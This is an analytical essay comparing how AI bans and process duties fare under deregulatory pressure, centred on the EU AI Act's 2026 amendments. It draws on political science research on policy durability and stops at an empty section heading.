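# Why bans on specific AI uses survive deregulatory pressure better than process duties

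## What counts as a ban, a process duty and a rule that lasts

Governments regulate technology mainly by forbidding particular products or uses, or by allowing them and requiring firms to take precautions, such as assessing risks, keeping records or registering with an authority. Most large technology laws do both. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, forbids a short list of practices, including social scoring. It places a far longer list of obligations on "high-risk" systems, meaning those with certain sensitive uses or inside regulated products.

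The claim is that bans outlast obligations when a government sets out to cut back its own rules. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, named the month-old AI Act as a burden on the technology sector in a report on European competitiveness, as Lazaro Cabrera (2025) recounts in *Europe’s Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk*. The European Commission responded with a package of amendments in November 2025. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the package aims to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all firms, and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones, by 2029. EU legislators passed the AI part in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It delayed the high-risk obligations by sixteen months for sensitive uses and by a year for regulated products. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent or make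 child sexual abuse material. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Colorado's legislators also retreated from a state law built on obligations.

### The plain forms

A ban forbids a product, practice or use outright, such as smoking in a restaurant's dining room. A process duty allows an activity but requires steps around it. For example, a restaurant may serve chicken, but must write a food-safety plan and log its fridge temperatures. A disclosure duty is a light process duty that requires only telling users, the public or an authority something, such as which allergens are in the food on a menu. The AI Act contains all three kinds of rule. It bans social scoring, requires risk management and documentation for high-risk systems, and requires AI-generated content to be marked.

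Scholars of regulation call process duties "management-based" rules, a subject Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has long written about. Coglianese and Nash explain in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that these rules focus on how a firm runs itself, while older environmental rules focused on technologies or emissions targets. *Leashes, not guardrails*, a paper on AI by Coglianese and Crum (2025), compares management-based rules to a dog's leash, which leaves room to roam as long as a human holds the other end. In their scheme, fixed rules are guardrails and a complete ban is closer to a roadblock.

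Their guardrails include both bans and requirements for how a developer must build a permitted system, such as the AI Act's demands on the statistical properties of training data. A firm that meets such a requirement may go ahead with the system, so the requirement belongs with the process duties when comparing survival.

Coglianese and Crum prefer process duties, which they call leashes, to bans. They argue that AI is too varied for regulators to know in advance what to prohibit, and that a ban can miss its target. If developers are forbidden to use race as a variable, for example, a model may still learn to discriminate from postcodes. This argument is about whether a rule works, which is separate from whether it lasts, since a badly aimed ban may stay on the books for decades while a well-designed duty disappears within two years.

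### Mixed forms

Many real rules fall between a ban and a process duty, and the simplest of these is a ban with exceptions. The AI Act, as *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* quotes it, forbids police to use live facial recognition and similar remote identification in public spaces "unless and in so far as" the use meets certain conditions. The distinction between bans with and without exceptions dates from the first draft in 2021. A presentation of that draft on file at the Council of the EU separates three "absolute" bans from the one on police identification.

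The treatment of excepted uses matters for any count of surviving rules. Most systems that escape an AI Act ban through an exception become high-risk systems, according to the Commission guidelines summarised in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A legislature that postpones the high-risk duties therefore also loosens the rules for these systems, even if the text of the bans stays the same.

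A second mixture is a ban that does not apply if safeguards are in place. The 2026 bans on sexual imagery work this way for many providers. A company may not market an app whose purpose is to undress people in photographs, whatever precautions it takes. A company with a general image generator breaks the rule only if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent them and to correct misuse. The European Union's legislators list what those measures could be, including data cleaning, training the model to refuse, output filters and abuse detection. The rule is an ordinary ban for the app maker. For the general provider it comes close to a process duty, but it carries the fines of a ban, up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The new bans are therefore only partly evidence that prohibitions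 do well under deregulation.

The third is the licence, such as a driving licence, which permits an otherwise banned activity on conditions. In The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, the American law professors Eric Biber and J.B. Ruhl describe permits as the paperwork and process by which agencies decide whether otherwise prohibited actions may go ahead. The legislature forbids the activity, and an agency authorises it on terms the agency chooses. The legal scholar Richard Epstein called this an "enormous power in the state", and Biber and Ruhl's longer study, *The Permit Power Revisited*, accepts that description as accurate.

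How close a licence comes to a ban depends on how hard it is to get. Biber and Ruhl describe a spectrum from specific permits, which can involve thousands of pages, public comment and months of review, to general permits, some of which require no paperwork. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, lets people fill wetlands in certain circumstances without filing a form. Light permits can also reduce political opposition, which may make a programme possible where a heavier one would fail. But they also give a deregulating government an easy way to loosen a ban, because it can replace specific permits with general ones and leave the prohibition in the statute untouched.

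### Four tests of durability

Political scientists have studied lasting policies mostly in welfare and climate. GOVTRAN's *Durable climate policies for turbulent times* defines a durable policy as one that endures and stays influential, and reports that researchers usually look for a policy to last at least one electoral cycle and ideally two. By that measure it is too early to call any AI ban durable, since the AI Act's first bans have applied only since February 2025 and its newest since last week.

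The chapter *Quest for Durability* cites Herbert Kaufman's 1976 claim that public policies eventually become immortal, and Paul Pierson's 1994 work on the welfare state, which treated dismantling as the rarer outcome. If most rules survive, the survival of a ban is weak evidence that bans are especially durable. It is more informative to compare how often bans and process duties survive the same pressure.

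Durability here means how far a rule keeps its legal force, start date, scope and enforcement, and there is a test for each.

**Was the rule repealed?** A law can be repealed on paper while its substance survives. In late 2025, for example, the European Commission proposed to repeal the EU's Data Governance Act but move its main obligations into another law. A count of repeals would also miss the draft AI Liability Directive, a boundary case that the Commission dropped in February 2025 before it became law.

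**Was it postponed?** A delay leaves a rule's text unchanged but moves the date it takes effect. Raposo (2026), who criticizes what she sees as overregulation in the AI Act, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the 2026 amendments were more cosmetic than real and that Brussels had only given itself more time. From the other side, a member of the European Parliament warned in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the wait gives firms a reason to market risky systems early. The warning has a firm legal basis, because a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the start date may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A sixteen-month delay can therefore become a lasting exemption for systems that reach the market in the meantime.

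**Was the rule narrowed?** Legislators can reduce the range of people or products a rule covers, or weaken what it requires. The AI Act once required firms to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any particular level. Regulators can also narrow a rule to protect it. When the US Environmental Protection Agency found that its permit rules might cover six million sources of greenhouse gases, it tried to defer the requirement for all but the largest. Biber and Ruhl report that industry challenged the deferral, partly betting that the system would collapse if the agency had to regulate every source.

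**Was the rule left unenforced?** National authorities have been able to enforce the AI Act's original bans since August 2025. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum found that none had announced any action under them. This could mean that firms comply, that authorities have not organised themselves, or that few firms ever used the banned practices.

A rule can pass some tests of whether it lasts and fail others. Suppose a parliament passes a law requiring drone delivery firms to file a noise assessment for every route over homes from January 2028. After the firms complain, parliament keeps the duty but moves the start to 2030 and exempts drones under five kilograms, which make nine in ten flights. When 2030 comes, inspectors check every assessment that the remaining firms owe and fine two of them. The duty is still law and is enforced, but it started two years late and does not cover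 most flights. Now suppose the same law also bans flights over school playgrounds, and parliament leaves the ban alone but nobody enforces it. The ban passes the tests of repeal, postponement and narrowing but fails the test of enforcement.

### Three explanations for the same pattern

If bans do last longer, there are at least three possible reasons, each with different consequences for anyone drafting a rule.

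One explanation is that bans are harder to cut because of their form. The simplification drive makes this somewhat plausible, since a programme that measures success by cuts to administrative burden gains little from repealing a ban, which generates little paperwork. Lazaro Cabrera notes that the Commission had named reporting obligations as its primary target in the AI Act. If form is the cause, a ban should outlast a process duty of similar cost, popularity and age, and a legislator who wants a rule to last would have reason to write it as a prohibition.

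Another possible explanation is selection. Legislators may pass only bans that cost industry little or please nearly everyone, while contentious ones are dropped in drafting or become process duties. The bans that pass would then seem durable because the vulnerable ones never became law. Consistent with this, data protection authorities had already acted against some of the AI Act's banned practices under older privacy law, so the new prohibition took little away from firms that were complying. The legislators of 2026 also called their new bans "closely tailored" and acknowledged that the conduct might already be a crime. However, *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) records that the final Act contained more prohibitions than the Commission had first proposed, so bargaining did not simply shorten the list, though the additions may also have been popular. If selection is the explanation, a ban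 that hurts a well-organised industry should be about as easy to remove as a costly duty, and a cheap, popular duty should last as well as a ban. Enforcement records should also be thin, because few firms were doing what the bans prohibit.

The remaining explanation is timing. When the pressure peaked, the AI Act's bans were in force but its high-risk duties were not. Legislators find it easier to hold back a rule that nobody yet follows than to remove one that firms have already paid to comply with. If this is right, a ban and a duty should be equally likely to survive when both are in force or when neither is. The literacy duty doesn't fit this explanation well, because it began to apply on the same day as the bans and legislators weakened it anyway.

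Timing is also hard to separate from form. The high-risk duties depend on harmonised standards, technical documents that give firms a presumption of compliance if they follow them. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one such standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The legislators gave the missing standards as a reason for delaying the duties. The bans didn't need standards, and they began to apply two days before the Commission published its guidelines on them. If process duties start late because of what they require, then some of the effect of timing comes from form.

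Comparisons that hold some of these factors still can pull the explanations apart.

| Rule, at the moment the cuts come | Form predicts | Selection predicts | Timing predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and duty of equal cost and popularity, both in force | Ban lasts longer | Both fare alike | Both last |
| Ban and duty of equal cost and popularity, neither in force | Ban lasts longer | Both fare alike | Legislators postpone both |
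| Costly, unpopular ban, in force | Lasts | Falls | Lasts |
| Cheap, popular duty, not yet in force | Exposed | Lasts | Legislators postpone it |

The 2026 bans on sexual imagery fit none of these rows because they did not exist when the cuts began, so timing cannot explain them. Form might explain why a legislature keeps a ban, but it is no particular reason to write a new one during a simplification exercise. Selection explains these bans most easily, because the harm was vivid, few firms would defend it in public, and the safeguards clause limited the burden on everyone else.

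## Reasons the form of a rule could affect its survival

Political scientists, psychologists and legal economists have studied questions relevant to whether a ban is likely to outlast a duty, mostly in research on other subjects, such as pension cuts or organ transplants. Their findings are mixed.

### Duties offer more to cut

A process duty has many adjustable parts. Suppose a law requires every employer with more than 50 staff to audit its hiring software each year, and 10,000 employers are that large. A government could ease the burden by raising the threshold to 250 staff, which would leave 2,000 employers, and requiring an audit only every three years. The number of audits would fall from 10,000 a year to about 670, a cut of 93%, while the duty remained law. The government could also shorten the audit form or delay the start date.

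A ban would be harder to weaken than a process duty on the same software. Legislators can add exceptions to a ban, narrow its definitions or allow permits, but each of these changes legalises something that was previously illegal, and opponents can describe the change in one sentence. Few voters will follow a dispute about how often a system must be audited, so legislators can loosen a process duty with less public attention.

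Governments usually prefer to cut gradually, even in a crisis. Pierson's *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (1996) examined cutbacks in Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden. Sweden seemed to offer the best opening for a radical break, with a right-of-centre coalition in office and a budget deficit above 14% of GDP in 1993. Yet the coalition kept the existing programmes and trimmed them. Unemployment benefit fell from 90% to 80% of previous earnings, claimants had to wait longer for payment, and the retirement age rose from 65 to 66. Pierson also noted that governments can cut less visibly by letting inflation shrink a benefit that the law does not link to prices.

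Benefit programmes resemble process duties in that both contain numbers that a legislature can change to weaken them. But Pierson's main finding was that the programmes survived. A government that can offer firms a later date or a higher threshold may feel less need to abolish a duty, whereas a ban that an industry finds intolerable leaves it fewer options short of repeal. Adjustable parts should therefore make duties more likely than bans to be postponed or narrowed, but could make them less likely to be repealed.

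### Duties wait on other people's work

Many process duties cannot start until others have done preparatory work. Before employers can audit hiring software, a standards body has to agree on how to measure bias, a regulator has to publish guidance, and enough auditors have to qualify. If each step independently has an 80% chance of being finished on time, the chance that all three are is about 51%. A ban on the software requires none of these steps. The EU's legislators delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties partly because technical standards were not ready.

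Legal scholars approach a similar difficulty through the distinction between rules and standards, where a "standard" is a broadly worded legal test, not a technical document. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when the law's content is decided, which is before people act for a rule and afterwards for a standard. A duty to manage risks "appropriately" is a standard. Firms have to spend money on it before any court has told them how much is enough, so they have good reason to ask for a delay until someone writes the details.

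Vague bans have the same weakness as vague duties. A law against "manipulative" interfaces leaves designers unsure what is prohibited, while a duty to keep a system's logs for six months is clear from the first day. Bans therefore have an advantage only to the extent that legislators write them more precisely. If delays by outside bodies explain why bans survive better, simple duties that don't depend on those bodies should start on schedule about as often as bans do.

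### Blame and taboo

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular acts than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. They therefore keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats or pass the decision to someone else. Pierson applies this to cutbacks, which impose tangible losses on a concentrated group in return for diffuse and uncertain gains. Governments therefore try to make the effects of cuts hard to detect, or hard to trace to a particular decision-maker.

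On this account, a ban is awkward to repeal because people can easily see the effect of the repeal and who caused it. If a parliament legalised apps that undress people in photographs, victims could point to the vote that made the apps lawful. Delaying a risk-assessment duty may do as much harm, but nobody can easily show that a missing assessment deprived a particular person of a job. Much of this depends on what the rule covers, however. Repealing a ban on a food dye would produce no obvious victim, while abolishing a duty to inspect fairground rides might produce several.

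The theory also fits regulation less well than it fits benefits. Pensioners know what they receive and punish politicians who take it away. Pierson attributes much of the welfare state's resilience to such groups, and found larger changes over the same period in industrial relations, macroeconomic policy and the ownership of public industries. The people a ban protects are often scattered, like the taxpayers in Pierson's account, and may not know the ban exists, so they are probably less likely than pensioners to defend it.

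Some bans are also protected because people find it offensive even to discuss lifting them. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that merely comparing it with ordinary goods is wrong. In one experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about a hospital manager. In half of the versions, the manager could either pay for a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or spend the $1 million on other hospital needs, such as equipment and salaries. Readers' outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 5.41 when he chose the other needs and 2.45 when he saved the boy. When he saved the boy, outrage averaged 1.51 if he decided quickly and 3.43 if he thought for a long time. In the other versions, he had to choose between two sick boys, and long thought lowered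 outrage from 4.37 to 3.18.

A minister who proposes to review a ban on selling organs suffers political damage even if the ban survives, so the safest course is not to begin a review. A duty to manage risk probably gets less of this protection, because its supporters have already accepted some risk in exchange for other benefits, and a change in the accepted level can look like a routine adjustment.

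The taboo is about the subject, though, and may be the reason for the ban. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active students about transactions such as buying votes, organs and adoption rights. Students who reacted more harshly also tended to want the transaction banned, with correlations of about 0.6. Legislators who respond to outrage will pass bans mainly on subjects where repeal would be unthinkable whatever form the rule took, which is the selection effect again.

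Taboos also weaken. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a trade-off they find outrageous once someone presents it as routine or tragic. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) adds that most of this research concerns low stakes, and that deference to sacred values must decline as the stakes rise because nobody can make unlimited sacrifices for every cause. By that argument, a taboo would continue to protect a ban on a cheap, repellent product but might not protect a ban that eliminated one of a country's major industries.

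### After the product has gone

An effective ban can remove its own opponents. When no firm may sell a product, its makers close, move abroad or switch to a substitute, and after some years few people have a commercial reason to lobby against the ban. Pierson describes more generally how organisations and individuals make commitments around an existing arrangement, until they would lose more by changing it than by keeping it.

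Some former makers of a banned product even become supporters of the ban. The political scientist Melnick, in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, recounts how American producers of CFCs, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, came to endorse the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted them. They endorsed it only after realising they could make windfall profits from it, which Congress eventually taxed away. The economist Bruce Yandle calls such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers", because Baptists support Sunday closing laws for moral reasons and bootleggers do so because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. Melnick regards the bootleggers as the junior partners, who cannot sustain a policy for long after the Baptists lose power. On this view, commercial allies may help a ban to last, but they cannot replace public support.

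A process duty lets the firms that oppose it keep operating. Firms under an audit requirement, for example, pay for it every year and usually have a trade association to complain through. However, firms that have already built a compliance department may come to like a rule that raises costs for newcomers. Melnick describes a school of political economists who explain most environmental law by such advantages, but thinks they greatly overstate the case.

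The mechanism also takes time, and it works only if the product disappears. Firms that still sell a banned product abroad keep their factories and their motive to seek repeal. Some AI practices may be easier to revive than a banned chemical, because a general model sold for lawful purposes can sometimes carry them out without special equipment.

### Reasons to expect the opposite

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated on a few people or spread across many. The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012), a recollection by Wilson's former student Paul Quirk, lists the four types. A policy is "interest-group" if both costs and benefits are concentrated, "clientelist" if only the benefits are, "entrepreneurial" if only the costs are, and "majoritarian" if neither is.

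A ban on an industry's main product is usually entrepreneurial in Wilson's terms, because a few firms stand to lose their business and know it, while each member of the public gains a little. Those firms should therefore fight harder and longer than the thousands of firms that share the moderate cost of a reporting duty. If only Wilson's categories mattered, such bans would be among the most fragile rules. However, organisers of a campaign against red tape can blur this contrast by adding many small costs into one large number.

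*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) sets out Wilson's explanation of how such laws pass. Legislators gain publicity by attacking a visible evil, preferably one they can personify in a corporation. They have little reason to compromise with the firms concerned, because a compromise would weaken the moral appeal that attracts support. This may be why legislators sometimes choose a ban when a duty would be enough. Wilson also held that the politics of amending a policy differ from the politics of adopting it, and that much depends on whether the original decision settled the moral argument. People soon take most new government powers for granted. A costly ban could therefore become secure if the moral question is settled before the industry recovers its influence.

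Melnick describes a gloomier view from Marver Bernstein, who argued in 1955 that regulatory laws come out of brief moments of public agitation. Attention then fades, and the agency gradually gives in to the firms it regulates because unorganised citizens cannot keep up the effort. On this view, a costly ban would stay in the statute but its enforcement would weaken. Wilson doubted such theories and sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test them, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. Melnick calls Bernstein's model seriously incomplete. American reformers of the 1960s and 1970s knew that firms could capture agencies, so they wrote strict deadlines, detailed rules and a right for citizens to sue into environmental statutes, and environmental regulation then grew stricter. Those devices can protect a process duty as readily as a ban.

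Process duties may also create their own defenders. An audit requirement gives work to auditors, consultants, software vendors and compliance officers, who would all lose if it were repealed. Political scientists call such effects policy feedback. Pierson's example from welfare is the American Association of Retired People, which by the late 1980s had 28 million members and a staff of 1,300. Politicians sometimes count on feedback. Patashnik and Zelizer describe President Lyndon Johnson's confidence that older Americans would mobilise to protect Medicare, their new health insurance. A ban creates fewer such jobs, except at firms that make substitutes.

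Patashnik (2008), in *Reforms at Risk*, asks why some celebrated reforms last while others do not. He told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that the political fight continues after a reform is enacted, and that policies can erode as well as face repeal. His case studies range from taxes to agriculture and healthcare, and a reviewer on the publisher's page for the book concludes from them that lasting reform depends partly on strategy and design. If so, a legislator could make a duty last by building a constituency for it, without turning it into a ban.

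The weakness of this argument for duties is that feedback starts only once a rule is in operation. If legislators postpone an audit requirement before it starts, no auditor yet earns a living from it. Compliance officers also work for the firms that want the duty gone, and may not be free to defend it. Feedback can also be negative. Patashnik's *Limiting Policy Backlash* describes how policies can provoke people or organisations to mobilise strongly against them during or after enactment. A duty with visible annual costs seems likely to provoke this reaction.

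Another disadvantage of precise rules is that they age. Fon and Parisi's *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* models how detailed laws should be, and includes the rate at which laws become obsolete as a factor, along with the volume of litigation. Courts can adapt a broad standard to new circumstances as cases arrive, but a precise rule stays as the legislators wrote it. Suppose a city had banned driverless vehicles in 1990. The ban would have had no practical effect for decades, until companies had such vehicles to sell, and then it would have obstructed an industry. A ban on advertising by fax would age differently, since almost nobody would care enough to remove it. Age therefore puts some bans under pressure while others survive because they no longer matter, and a count of surviving bans would include the irrelevant ones.

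### How selection alone could produce the pattern

In a hypothetical case, lawmakers consider 100 bans and 100 process duties. In each group, 50 would be cheap for industry and 50 costly. The lawmakers pass all the duties and all the cheap bans, but only 5 of the costly bans. A deregulating government later repeals 10% of the cheap rules and 60% of the costly ones, regardless of their form.

| | Passed | Repealed | Share repealed |
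|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap bans | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Costly bans | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| **All bans** | 55 | 8 | 15% |
| Cheap duties | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Costly duties | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| **All duties** | 100 | 35 | 35% |

Duties are removed more than twice as often as bans, but a rule's form made no difference to whether it survived. The whole gap arises because costly rules are more likely to be removed, and half of the duties that passed were costly, compared with 9% of the bans.

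The size of the gap depends on how many costly bans lawmakers reject. If they had passed 25 of the costly bans, the government would have repealed 20 of 75 bans, or 27%, only 8 points below the rate for duties. The gap widens if rejected bans come back as duties. Suppose all 45 costly bans that failed return as equally costly duties and pass. There are then 145 duties, 95 of them costly, and the government repeals 62, or 43%, while the rate for bans is still 15%.

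Overall repeal rates therefore cannot separate selection from a true effect of form, but a comparison of rules with similar costs can. In the example, 60% of costly bans and 60% of costly duties are repealed. If form protected bans, costly bans would be repealed less often than costly duties.

The effect of form is hard to test because selection leaves few costly bans to study. Suppose form halved the repeal rate of these bans, from 60% to 30%. With only five such bans and independent decisions on each, two or fewer would be repealed about 84% of the time. If form had no effect, this would still happen about 32% of the time. Seeing two or fewer repeals would therefore favor an effect of form by less than three to one.

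Bans that became costly after they passed could help show whether form affects survival. Like the imaginary city's ban on driverless vehicles, they passed when they cost little, so selection no longer explains why they survive. If they lasted as well as bans that stayed inexpensive, the better explanation would be form, or at least the habit of leaving old laws alone. Comparing them with duties that became costly in the same way would separate those two explanations. *How long do policy changes matter*, an author's summary of a study of referendum results, reports that policies likely to attract more interest after the vote lasted less well, although the effect was not dramatic. The sample does not isolate bans, but it gives some support to the idea that rules survive partly because they attract little attention.

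Drafting records would also help, because they show which bans legislators considered and dropped, and what replaced them. Bans that a court or an agency imposed would help too, because legislators did not select them.

Such a comparison would have to match rules on their politics as well as their cost. In The Regulatory Review, Quirk objects that Wilson's typology ignores whether an issue sets liberals against conservatives or divides each camp internally, which he thinks is the most important thing to know about an issue in a polarised period. A costly ban that both camps support could survive a change of government that would end a cheap duty associated with one party.

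## The EU AI Act: bans extended while high-risk duties were postponed

The AI Act contains both bans and process duties, and the same legislators amended both within eight months, under the same pressure to cut costs. Differences between countries, decades or governments therefore cannot explain why some of its rules fared better than others, though differences in cost, popularity or readiness still could.

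### The law before the cuts

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules were to take effect in stages over three years. The bans came first, on 2 February 2025, along with firms' duty to ensure AI literacy among their staff. Penalties for breaking the bans followed on 2 August 2025, according to *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a client note from the law firm Paul, Weiss. Duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began the same day.

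Article 5 of the Act originally banned eight practices: harmful manipulation, exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, social scoring, predicting crimes from personality profiles alone, indiscriminate scraping of faces from the internet, recognising emotions at work or in schools, inferring traits such as religion from biometric data, and live facial recognition by police in public places. The facial recognition ban covers only use, so firms may still sell the technology, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

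The high-risk duties include rules on training data, documentation and human oversight. They were to start later, on 2 August 2026 for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and border control, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices.

### From proposal to law

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a single act that amends several laws at once. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would no longer start on a fixed date. They would apply to sensitive uses six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were ready, and to products twelve months after. Even if the tools were never ready, the duties would apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The proposal would also move the AI literacy duty from firms to the Commission and national governments,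 and providers would no longer have to register systems used in sensitive areas that they judge not to be high-risk. It would not add any bans or change the existing ones.

The Commission expected these changes to save between €297 million and €433 million. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), breaks down the estimate. The literacy change accounts for €222.75 million, the new high-risk dates for €68 million to €204 million, and relief for medium-sized companies for €2.5 million. That leaves about €4 million for everything else, including registration. The literacy change therefore makes up between half and three quarters of the expected savings.

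The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its position on 13 March 2026. It accepted most of the proposal but replaced the movable start date for high-risk duties with fixed dates, restored a shorter form of registration, and added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Two parliamentary committees adopted their position on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. It had the same fixed dates and its own ban on non-consensual sexual images. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, an Irish member who was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, with spearheading the ban. Since both institutions had already backed a ban, they had little left to settle on whether to have one.

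They disagreed more about industrial AI, but reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its announcement, and the Council followed on 29 June. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The first high-risk duties would otherwise have begun six days later.

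### What happened to each group of rules

| Rules | First due | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | February 2025 | Wording unchanged |
| Bans on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | Not in the original Act | Added, from 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy duty | February 2025 | Weakened |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Dates unchanged |
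| Disclosure duties, including marking AI-generated content | August 2026 | On time, but older systems had four more months to mark content |
| High-risk duties, sensitive uses | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties, machinery | August 2027 | Moved to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Registration of systems judged not high-risk | August 2026 | Kept, with less information |

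The European Union's legislators left the wording of the eight original bans unchanged. They added two new points to the list and two paragraphs that apply only to those points, and they restated the February 2025 start date for the original eight. But the Commission had not proposed changing any of the eight, so their survival is closer to one decision than to eight separate ones.

The postponement delayed safeguards on uses closely related to the banned ones. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, for example, but allows police and migration authorities to use it as a high-risk system. The safeguards on that use were due to begin in August 2026 and will now begin in December 2027.

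Legislators also loosened a prohibition in EU data protection law, which forbids processing sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity, outside listed exceptions. The AI Act had created an exception for providers of high-risk systems who need such data to find and correct bias. The amendments extend it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI. The Commission's draft left out the condition that the processing be strictly necessary, but the Council restored it. The wording of the prohibition itself did not change, so a count of repealed bans would not include this change.

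The high-risk duties were reduced as well as postponed. Companies with up to 749 employees and limited turnover or assets can now use the simplified documentation previously available to small and medium-sized firms. Providers who judge their own system not to be high-risk must still register it, but they no longer have to publish their reasons or the countries where they sell it, according to *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and several allies. They must still write down their assessment and show it to authorities on request.

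Legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. For example, AI that only makes a lift's service more efficient now falls outside the definition unless its failure would endanger someone.

The change for machinery is harder to classify. AI that stops a factory robot when a worker comes near would have fallen under the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Commission must now write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. On paper, the duties have only moved to another law. EDRi and its allies doubt that they will be preserved in full, because machinery law deals with physical safety and was not designed for bias or the monitoring of workers.

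### The literacy duty as a test of timing

By July 2026 the AI literacy duty and the original bans had both applied for almost eighteen months, and firms that obeyed the duty had already paid for training. Legislators still weakened the duty, which the timing explanation does not predict.

Firms now need only take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. A company that offers its staff a short online course probably complies, even if they learn little from it.

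Legislators said that a strict duty did not suit every kind of firm and burdened smaller ones most. The Commission had also complained that the obligation was "unspecified". Vagueness cannot be the whole reason, because the ban on manipulative AI is also open-ended and negotiators did not rewrite it.

The bans may have survived because they cost companies little, rather than because they were bans. This explanation is better than the idea that they survived because they were already in force, since the AI literacy duty was also in force and the proposal still weakened it. That duty applied to every firm that provided or used AI, and changing it was the largest single saving in the proposal. A ban on social scoring affects few companies, so removing it would save almost nothing. The Commission estimated savings only for rules it wanted to change, so no comparable figure exists for the bans.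 The literacy case cannot show whether the duty was weakened because it was a duty or because it was expensive.

This case shows how easily legislators can weaken a duty by degrees. The Commission wanted to remove the obligation from firms altogether, while data protection authorities and consumer groups wanted to keep it unchanged. The final text keeps the obligation on firms but requires little of them. A ban on emotion recognition in schools would have given legislators fewer ways to compromise.

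### Duties that kept their dates

Several process duties kept their original start dates in the same negotiations. Legislators did not change the date for general-purpose models, and the Commission's powers to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. These duties apply to some of the most powerful companies in the industry, which might have won a delay if process duties were inherently weak.

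New disclosure duties began on the same day, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission had published its guidelines on them less than two weeks earlier, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes. Legislators made one concession, giving generative systems already on the market until 2 December to mark their output in machine-readable form. The Commission had proposed six extra months and Parliament's committees three, and the final law gave four.

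The marking duty therefore became binding on older systems on the day the new bans began. But the maximum fine for failing to mark content is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), less than half the maximum for breaking the ban.

Firms can meet the duties that stayed on schedule without waiting for harmonised standards. Model developers and companies that mark content can each follow a code of practice. This fits the idea that duties are delayed because they depend on other bodies. However, the literacy duty needed no standards either, and legislators cut it for other reasons.

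Enforcement of process duties also grew stronger in one respect. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, is now the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own corporate group's general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some areas, including policing, border control and finance. The Office can enter business premises, copy records, seal offices and order companies to give it access to their systems. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Commission estimated that its proposed transfer of supervision and a related testing scheme would need 53 full-time staff, only 15 of whom it could find internally.

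A large company may prefer one supervisor in Brussels to 27 national ones, so centralised enforcement was also partly a simplification. But legislators added a new liability for companies. If a customer turns a firm's AI system into a high-risk one, the firm must generally share documentation and known failures with that customer, and can now be fined if it refuses.

### A ban that contains a process duty

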